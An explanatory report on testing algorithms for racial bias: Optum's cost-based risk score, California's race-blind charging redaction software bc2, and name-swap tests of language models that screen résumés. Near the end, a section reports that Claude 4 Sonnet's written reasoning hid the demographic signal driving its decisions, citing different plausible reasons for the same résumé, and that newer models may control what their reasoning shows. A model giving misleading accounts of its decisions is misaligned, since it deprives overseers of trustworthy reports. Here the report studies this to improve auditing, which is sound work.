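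To estimate how many places Black patients lost this way, the researchers compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the next pair were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is a measure of how large the gap was, but 46.5% is a poor forecast of what better software would achieve. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any software in advance, and it never gave a place to a sicker white patient from below the cut-off.

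### Why a test against cost passes

The researchers found almost no racial gap when they checked the scores against spending. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who had tested calibration by race before release, using the spending label in the data, would have had good reason to approve the software.

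An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient each have four chronic conditions. The white patient sees specialists regularly, and the bills come to $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. The Black patient lives far from the clinic and misses appointments, so the bills come to $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year. The software predicts both totals exactly, and the program accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000.

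| Chronic conditions | White patient's cost | Black patient's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $12,000 (accepted) | $8,000 |
| 6 | $18,000 (accepted) | $12,000 (accepted) |

A white patient needs only four conditions to get in and a Black patient needs six, yet a tester who compares the predictions with the next year's bills finds no mistakes. If the label is "costs at least $12,000", the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero for both races, and the scores are calibrated. The fairness metrics that conflicted over COMPAS can all be met when prediction is perfect, so the software passes all of them.

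The same reasoning works for averages. Write H for the number of conditions and a for the spending per condition, which differs by race, so that cost is a × H. If Black and white patients with the same score have the same average cost, then

a(Black) × average H(Black) = a(white) × average H(white)

and therefore

average H(Black) ÷ average H(white) = a(white) ÷ a(Black)

In the example the ratio is 3,000 ÷ 2,000, so at every score Black patients are one and a half times as sick as white patients. Predicting cost more accurately would not shrink that gap. The tester cannot calculate the gap because neither the scores nor the bills include H.

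In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* also found lower spending on Black enrollees, but much higher use of emergency departments, among nearly 2 million people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The differences persisted among people who went to the same clinicians or institutions.

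The impact ratio, which does not use the label, would also have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients is therefore 0.63, which would suggest bias against them under the four-fifths rule. But Black patients in the sample were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the ratio does not account for this difference.

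The industry's own evaluations had the same flaw. When the Society of Actuaries compared the 10 most widely used tools, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost rather than need.

### Optum's defence

Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading. In the statement that Morse quotes, the company said the study had confirmed that the model predicted cost well. It also said that cost was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

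The study partly tests the claim about doctors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the number of patients from each score band but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

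There is a serious case for using cost as the target, because care management exists partly to save money. But these programs save money mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. When the researchers trained new models, they showed that total cost is a crude guide even to the savings.

New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. In their letter, they objected that past spending favoured white patients, who had had better access to care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

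### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Each model was trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

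| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. These patients accounted for a smaller share of total spending but almost the same share of avoidable spending, 18.2% compared with 18.7%. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost very little by ranking patients on illness. Predicting avoidable cost would have served that goal better than either method.

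The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

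This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, since little else changed. It is weaker evidence of how well the new version would work. The new label included health and the researchers judged it by a measure of health, so a large improvement was expected. They also used only past data. The paper describes plans to include the changes in a later version of the product, but it reports no effects on patients, and no later study appears to have measured whether the new label brought Black patients more care or better health.

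### Whether the sickest patients benefit most

Choosing patients by illness, even with a perfect ranking, means assuming that the sickest gain the most from the program. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, point out that someone in a coma may be extremely ill and have little use for care management, while a patient who has just started insulin may need only modest care but benefit greatly from help. Randomized trials of these programs have had mixed results, and some found no effect on hospital use.

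Sheth and colleagues compared two groups of clinics in Washington State, covering 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients. Both groups first ranked patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. In September 2024 one group switched to ranking the same patients by how much the program would reduce that risk. The switch reduced visits and stays by 92 per 1,000 patient-months compared with the trend at the other clinics, with similar effects across racial groups.

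The study shows that changing what a model predicts can make a difference in live use, which the Obermeyer study could not show. But neither group of clinics ranked patients by cost, so the study doesn't test the correction to Optum's software. The clinics were not randomized, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, which runs the program and earns its income by reducing hospital use. Fewer visits can also mean worse access to care rather than better health.

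### Finding a second measure

A tester needs at least one measure of the goal besides the label used to train the model. The tester can then group people by score and compare that measure across races within each group. Optum, the algorithm's manufacturer, needed no new data for its test because it could count chronic conditions in the records it already held. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) tells developers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, which they can do before training a model.

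A cost label does not always fail this check. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two of their own company's cost models on Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. Among patients in the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients of similar ages averaged 21.7. Rode and Leida suggest that leaving past costs out of the inputs helped. That is plausible, because past costs predict future costs partly by reflecting a person's access to care rather than how sick they are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the Obermeyer case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased.

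The Milliman result also shows how a second measure can share the flaw of the first. The company's software identified chronic conditions from insurance claims, so it missed any condition that no doctor had recorded, as Rode and Leida acknowledge. If Black and white patients with the same score each have four recorded conditions, but the Black patients have one more that nobody diagnosed, the test misses the gap. Underdiagnosis is a known problem in medical data, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but only people who get tested have them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what a tester can learn about fairness and accuracy when outcomes are recorded for only some people.

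Some newer methods try to choose between labels automatically. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) estimate how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group, and treat a large difference between groups as a warning about the label. With 1,024 patients, their method flagged total cost and favoured chronic conditions as the label. That agrees with Obermeyer and colleagues, but the answer was already known, and the method can only rank labels that someone has collected.

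A second measure is harder to get for some goals than for others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates goals that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from goals that people could measure but usually don't, such as detailed health needs. To measure health needs, a hospital could pay doctors to assess a random sample of patients, including those with low scores. A few hundred assessments might be enough to reveal a large gap, even if they were too few to train a model.

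The available measures of crime tend to have a common source. Convictions normally begin with an arrest, so they miss the same undetected offences as arrest data and are a weak check on it. Similarly, the labels Amsterdam used from past welfare investigations depend on whom officials chose to investigate.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for cases where the outcome a model is meant to predict cannot be measured. The test checks whether the model predicts several acceptable stand-ins for that outcome better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish that it passed for race. Testing Optum's software against race would probably have missed the problem, because the average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th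 for white patients, so a patient's score revealed little about race. To catch the problem with this method, a tester would have had to suspect that the software was measuring access to care and find data on access.

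## Race-blind charging in California: proxies left in the text

Since January 2025, California prosecutors have had to make a first decision on whether to charge a suspect without knowing anyone's race. They read a police report with names, skin colour and mentions of race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own redaction software, bc2, which half of the state's counties use. It met the law's redaction requirements in 96.7% of the narratives they tested, but the law doesn't cover other strong proxies for race, such as addresses.

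### Why deleting race does not delete the information

A system that never uses a protected attribute satisfies "fairness through unawareness." This standard offers little protection because proxies among the inputs still reveal the attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) called this problem redundant encoding, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) rejected unawareness because of it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* gives a person's browsing history as an example of a diffuse proxy.

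Suppose half of a county's suspects are Black and half are white, and that each of ten details appears in 60% of reports on Black suspects and 40% of reports on white suspects. A reader who guesses race from one detail is right 60% of the time. If the details are independent, a reader who goes with the majority of the ten is right 73% of the time, and with fifty such details, 92% of the time. The gain is usually smaller with real details because they overlap (a street and a shop on that street give much the same information), but deleting any one of them still makes little difference.

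A tester can look for proxies one input at a time. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes a test that checks each value of an input separately. In a standard census dataset, it flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. Mutual information, a common alternative, measures how much one variable reveals about another on average, so it can overlook rare values that strongly indicate a protected attribute. By that measure, "United States" as a native country was more informative about being Asian or Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam". Checking inputs one at a time can't show what they reveal in combination. For that, a tester can train a model to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs together, as Walia and colleagues did with police reports.

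### What the rule removes

The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) list three "direct means" of identifying race that prosecutors' offices must remove for suspects, victims and witnesses: stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour or complexion. Offices may also remove indirect clues but don't have to. In the guidelines' sample of a redacted report, the suspect still has "long black hair". The preamble to the 2022 law, quoted in the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), described a more ambitious model in which offices remove all data that could reveal a suspect's race.

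A prosecutor first reads the redacted report and decides only whether the case deserves any charge. The same prosecutor then reviews the full file, including any photographs and video, chooses the specific charges, and must explain any change of mind about whether to charge. The guidelines tell offices to validate redaction software on representative documents before using it. That means checking that the software removes the right information, which is narrower than checking whether a reader can still work out someone's race.

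### Testing the redaction

bc2 uses GPT-4.1, a large language model, to find the narrative in a police report and replace sensitive details with labels such as "[Suspect 1]". It goes beyond the state's list by also removing locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour. To test it, the researchers filed 819 public records requests and obtained 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. They measured redaction on 1,067 of these, choosing reports with narratives of at least 250 words and no details already blacked out. One missed name was enough to fail a whole narrative.

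| Share of narratives containing | Before redaction | First version of bc2 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name | 97.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| Stated race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| A targeted physical description | 23.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| A location | 97.8% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Any of these | 99.7% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The latest version failed on 3.3% of narratives, not counting locations, which the law doesn't cover. The first version had often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man and foreign-language text that hinted at ethnicity. The team found these errors during validation and rewrote the instructions to the language model, which cut the overall failure rate from 30.0% to 6.7%. The first version's instructions had seemed sensible, so this is a good argument for testing. But offices had already used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025, so some of the improvement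 may have come too late for those cases.

The true failure rates are probably somewhat higher than reported. The researchers acknowledge that they used the same reports to find errors and to measure the improvement. They also used another language model, GPT-5.5, to look for missed details, and corrected its results using a human reviewer's judgements on 103 documents, only 25 of which had narratives of 250 words or more. If 3.3% of long narratives fail, a sample of 25 would contain fewer than one failure on average, so the human review could reveal little about what GPT-5.5 had missed.

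Offices that used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports it processed. The denominator appears to include all 93,091 cases referred in Los Angeles County, although that county's office gave no figures for failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is 1.6%. It was 3.8% in Contra Costa County and 0.02% in San Luis Obispo County, which suggests that offices differ in how they notice or record errors.

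Prosecutors' prior knowledge was a bigger obstacle to blind review than redaction errors. The offices that gave reasons listed 3,680 cases in which the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, compared with 1,138 in which the software had missed something. Testing the software on a set of documents could not have revealed the problem of prior knowledge.

### How much the remaining text reveals

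To measure how much the reports still revealed about race, the researchers used 1,445 reports that each had a single arrestee and stated that person's race. Another language model, grok-4.3, looked for many kinds of clue, such as clothing, vehicles, speech and neighbourhood, and scored each from 0 to 100 by how strongly it suggested that the arrestee was not white. A logistic regression then combined the scores into a probability. The researchers tested each prediction on a report the regression had not seen, then repeated the test after removing the clues that the law or bc2 would hide.

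The researchers judged the predictions by the within-county area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that, given one white and one non-white arrestee from the same county, the model assigns the non-white arrestee the higher probability of being non-white. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Comparing people within a county matters because prosecutors always know where they work. The baseline model used only information that a prosecutor would need or already have, such as the alleged offence and the county's demographics.

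| Information available to the model | Within-county AUC | Share of the signal above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 | 100% |
| After removing what the law requires | 0.702 | 59% |
| After removing everything bc2 targets | 0.627 | 34% |
| Baseline | 0.529 | 0% |

An office that complied perfectly with the law would therefore leave more than half of the removable signal in place. Walia and colleagues report that bc2's additional redactions eliminate 43.1% of what remains. The rounded AUCs give nearly the same result:

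(0.702 − 0.627) ÷ (0.702 − 0.529) = 0.075 ÷ 0.173 ≈ 43%

The figure depends on the baseline, and the reduction would be 37% if measured against a coin toss. It is also less certain than a decimal place implies, because the 95% confidence intervals were 0.659 to 0.726 for the legal standard and 0.579 to 0.664 for bc2.

These AUCs describe ideal redaction. The researchers removed categories of clue from the model's inputs, so the AUCs don't reflect details that bc2 misses in practice. Grok-4.3 apparently scored the original reports, so a suspect's name could have influenced how it interpreted the clothing or the car. That would make the remaining clues look more revealing than they are.

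A low AUC can also mean that the model was too weak to find the signal. Using a different method, based on numerical summaries of the whole text, the researchers got an AUC of only 0.673 on unredacted reports, which they attributed to the small sample. An auditor who had used only that method might have concluded that even unredacted reports revealed fairly little about race.

People may find different clues than models do. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier pilot in San Francisco, in which a member of the research team guessed from redacted reports whether a Black suspect was involved. The reader achieved an AUC of 0.65 when judging reports one at a time and 0.70 when comparing pairs, while a model reached 0.75. A model given only the alleged crime reached 0.63. The Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* says the lab's earlier tool hid race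 "close to the theoretical limit", which is fair for the human reader but less so for the model. Neither study tested whether experienced prosecutors could do better.

### Whether blind review changes charging decisions

The bc2 study measured what prosecutors could infer about race and has no data on whether redaction changed whom they charged, but the San Francisco pilot does. Prosecutors in the pilot charged 57% of the roughly 400 felony cases they first reviewed blind, compared with 52% of other cases. After adjusting for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other factors, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and supervisors could reassign cases, so the comparison was not fully randomized. There was also little evidence that the office treated suspects differently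 by race before the pilot, so blinding had little to correct.

In that pilot, prosecutors reversed 144 of their 416 blind decisions, about a third, after seeing the full file. New evidence may have justified many of those reversals, but the full file also revealed race. Poggio (2025) reports in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that Yolo County, which adopted blind review in 2021, found no statistically significant difference in charging by race.

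Evidence on whether prosecutors are biased is mixed. In *Race and Class*, Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) gave prosecutors invented cases, randomly varied the defendant's race, and found no evidence of bias in charging. But a study of 36,659 people in the federal system, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite, traced much of the racial gap in sentences to prosecutors' initial choice of charges, especially those with mandatory minimum sentences. California's blind step would not address this problem directly, because prosecutors choose specific charges only after seeing the full file. It would also miss the pattern Clark (2026) found in *Stacking the Charges*, in which prosecutors in Cook County, Illinois, added more secondary charges in cases with Black defendants.

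A randomized trial should provide better evidence. In their registration, *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned for about 49,000 cases at five sites. The main outcome was the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. They calculated an 81% chance of detecting an effect if the gap was 2.75 percentage points and blinding removed nine-tenths of it, so the trial could easily miss a smaller effect. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently finished, but they gave no results.

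### Proxies that are also relevant

Some proxies for race also matter to the charging decision, so removing all of them from a police report would take out information the prosecutor needs. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who argue that withholding such information can make decisions less accurate for everyone.

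bc2 avoids part of this cost by hiding which place a report refers to while keeping the connections between places. A prosecutor can see that the suspect returned to "[Street 1]", where the victim lives, without learning the street's name. Other clues are harder to separate from the evidence. Walia and colleagues think a victim's words should usually stay as spoken, even if the dialect hints at race. bc2 does translate foreign-language text, but it labels the translation, so the prosecutor still learns that someone used another language.

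Removing a proxy can also hide a disparity that a decision-maker could have corrected. Suppose police make one arrest for every 5 offences in one neighbourhood and one for every 10 in another. Two previous arrests then represent about 10 offences by a suspect from the first neighbourhood and about 20 by a suspect from the second. A prosecutor who knows the neighbourhoods can allow for this difference, but only if the locations are left in the report.

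In *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, Shaffer (2023) found evidence in North Carolina court records from 2010 to 2019 that some prosecutors use their discretion to reduce racial disparities in sentences. According to Tambornino's *Justice without Sight?*, Shaffer warns that blinding these prosecutors to race could increase disparities. This is a serious objection, although Shaffer's evidence concerns sentences, and California's prosecutors still see race before making a final decision.

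Redaction also leaves the police officer's account intact. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, found that introducing body-worn cameras across North Carolina reduced incarceration rates for Black people by 10.5%, and they warn that police reports may reflect racial bias. If an officer exaggerates how violently a Black suspect behaved, a prosecutor reading the redacted report will get the same exaggeration without knowing the suspect's race, which might have raised doubts about it.

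### Why testers still need to know race

Walia and colleagues could measure the proxies only because the reports they studied recorded the arrestee's race. Testers without such records sometimes guess race from names and addresses, which can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a hiring tool advances 60% of 800 white applicants and 45% of 200 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The tester guesses race correctly for 90% of the white applicants and 80% of the Black applicants, and places the rest in the other group. If these errors are unrelated to who advances, the tester will measure a ratio of about 0.84.

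| Race as guessed | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 760 | 450 | 59% |
| Black | 240 | 120 | 50% |

The apparent impact ratio is 0.84, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule even though the tester guessed race correctly for 88% of applicants. A third of the people in the "Black" group are white, and their higher selection rate hides much of the gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the same mixing of groups shrinks the disparities that regression audits measure, even when the guesses are highly accurate overall.

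An organization can hide race from the person making a decision and still keep it for testing. The California Department of Justice requires counties to record suspects' race when the prosecutor's decision changed or the blind review failed, and to make the anonymized data available to researchers.

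## Language models that screen job applicants: simple and realistic tests

Employers and recruitment platforms use large language models to read résumés and recommend whom to interview. Testers can check such a model for bias before release with a counterfactual test that changes only the name on a résumé. The result depends heavily on what else is in the prompt (the text the model receives). In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias in a short, simple test. When they added details about the employer and told the models to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

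### Swapping the names

The method comes from experiments on human employers. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that, in Boston and Chicago, fictitious résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings from US companies and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

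In most pairs both candidates get the same answer, so the gap comes from the rest. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate advances, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and N the total number of pairs, the gap in interview rates is

(b − c) ÷ N

For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, this was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. It calculates

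(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. GPT-3.5's result was about 186.

The table shows seven of the 14 models. The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model and release date | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs in which the two races got different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 2.1, favouring white names | 1.9, favouring men | 5.8% |
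| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | Not significant | 5.8, favouring women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 0.6, favouring Black names | 1.9, favouring women | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 3.0, favouring Black names | 0.8, favouring women | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 1.0, favouring Black names | 2.1, favouring women | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant | 7.4% |
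| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 1.6, favouring Black names | 0.7, favouring women | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues found that none of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 they also tested for gender favoured men. They think developers reversed the direction of the bias through post-training, the stage that teaches a model how to respond to users. This explanation fits the figures, but the researchers tested only one model from 2023 and did not study the training.

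Most of these gaps are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced only about 25% of candidates. Its 5.8-point gap means that roughly 28% of women and 22% of men advanced, an impact ratio of about 0.79.

Names can change a model's answers even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5 did, but 871 of those differences favoured the white name and 904 the Black name. A tester could learn more by also swapping one white name for another. If that changed just as many answers, the model would be sensitive to names in general. This would still be a problem for an applicant who lost an interview, but it wouldn't be evidence of racial bias.

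### Adding the employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real résumés from the information technology field and dropped nine very long ones. They signalled race and sex through names and pronouns. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, and two sizes of Gemma 3.

Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs about fairness. The researchers averaged the results over all four. The instructions seemed to work in the simple test, where the four open models tested (Mistral and the Gemmas) had racial gaps of about two points or less.

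The realistic version added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first. They returned when the researchers also told the models that the job usually drew more than 200 applications, that only 10 people could be interviewed, and that only about the top 10% should pass. With some individual anti-bias instructions, the gap reached 15 points.

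Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller. The gaps had the same direction when the researchers used details from General Motors and Palantir. Meta's page includes language about welcoming people from varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, but removing it made little difference.

Part of the explanation may be that few candidates were rejected in the simple test. Mistral advanced 87% of candidates in the simple version and 40% in the realistic one. When a model rejects few people, few are close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter. But selectivity alone doesn't produce a gap, since GPT-oss-120b advanced only 13% of candidates in the test by Gao and colleagues and had no significant racial gap.

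A gap of a given size produces a lower impact ratio when a smaller share of applicants is selected. An 11-point gap around an average selection rate of 87% could be 92.5% against 81.5%, a ratio of 0.88. Around an average of 40%, it would be 45.5% against 34.5%, a ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so an employer can't dismiss the result on the grounds that it favours groups that have often faced discrimination.

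The realistic test was still much simpler than actual hiring. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, and they did not study how recruiters use a model's recommendations. Human reviewers may not correct much of a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated AI with racial preferences. Even when the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

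### Reasons that never mention race

A recruiter may not be able to catch bias by reading the model's reasons. In tests where the decisions showed significant bias, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found race or gender given as a reason.

The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which has a mode that produces longer reasoning before it answers. In one test, it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the demographic signal. Its reasoning never acknowledged that signal. One résumé described an electrical engineer with a long military career. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills and leadership, but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, citing government experience and an outdated format.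 Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other.

A model's written reasons are therefore a poor substitute for comparing its decisions, and they may become a weaker check as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models the company has tested at controlling what its own reasoning contains.

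### Colleges as a proxy for race

Karvonen and Marks tested whether a college could act as a proxy for race. They removed the names from the résumés and added one line describing the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students have historically been white. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta.

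With Meta's details in the prompt, the open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests prestige and academic focus, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Morehouse is also a men's college, so its name reveals the candidate's sex. The stronger evidence is that the gap shrank when the researchers neutralized the models' internal representation of race and gender. They had identified that representation using entirely different texts.

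### Correcting the model from inside

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage of processing. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that texts with more of the concept lie further along it. Karvonen and Marks used this to remove information about race and gender while the model was running. For race, the method works like this:

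1. Run the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move each activation v to that midpoint:

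v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the position of v along the race direction. If the averages for the two groups are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. Activations at 3.4 and 0.8 both move to 2, while their components at right angles to the race direction stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model and for every word or word fragment in the prompt.

The correction reduced the gaps to less than one point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It worked for the college names and for the selective prompts. The table shows its side effects, including the change in score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

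| Model | Interview rate, simple test | Interview rate, realistic test | Realistic test after correction | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates in the realistic tests mainly to the removal of bias. Removing bias can't explain all of the change in Gemma 3 12B. Each résumé appeared equally often for both groups, so closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one would increase the average by six points, but the average rose by 13.5. The correction apparently also made the model more lenient towards everyone, and an employer would need to check whether it still picked good candidates.

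The method requires access to the model's activations, which an employer using a commercial model over the internet doesn't normally have. The researchers tested it only on the four open models. It is still more promising than adding another instruction to the prompt, because it was derived from one set of texts and worked on quite different ones.

### Why other tests point the other way

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan reported a strong preference for white names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that white-associated names did better than Black-associated names in 85% of their tests, and that the bias was most extreme against Black men. The 85% measures how often white-associated names did better, not by how much, so it can't be compared with a 12-point gap in interview rates.

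Wilson and Caliskan also tested a different kind of system. They used embedding models, which turn a job description and a résumé into two lists of numbers, j and r, and measure how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (j · r) ÷ (length of j × length of r)

The system then ranks résumés by similarity. Nobody asks it whether to interview a person or tells it to be fair, so any link in its training text between certain names and certain occupations can affect the ranking directly. The models in the tests by Karvonen and Marks were trained further to answer questions as assistants, and they may have overcorrected. This explanation is likely but not established, because no study here compares the two kinds of system on the same résumés.

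Gaebler and colleagues, also in 2024, had language models evaluate applications for teaching jobs. Webster describes the biases they found as moderate but robust. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites the same research as finding no significant differences with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3, two models from 2023. Either way, the effects were much smaller than those in the realistic prompts, and the research covered only one occupation.

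The wording of the job advert also affects scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's sex or race outright and asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited the candidate. Scores fell for women when adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and for non-white candidates when adverts used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The models, which included Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, so part of the effect may come from the type of job. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which examines a Japanese setting, describes scoring in favour of women as widespread but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the tester frames the task and on gendered language in the advert.

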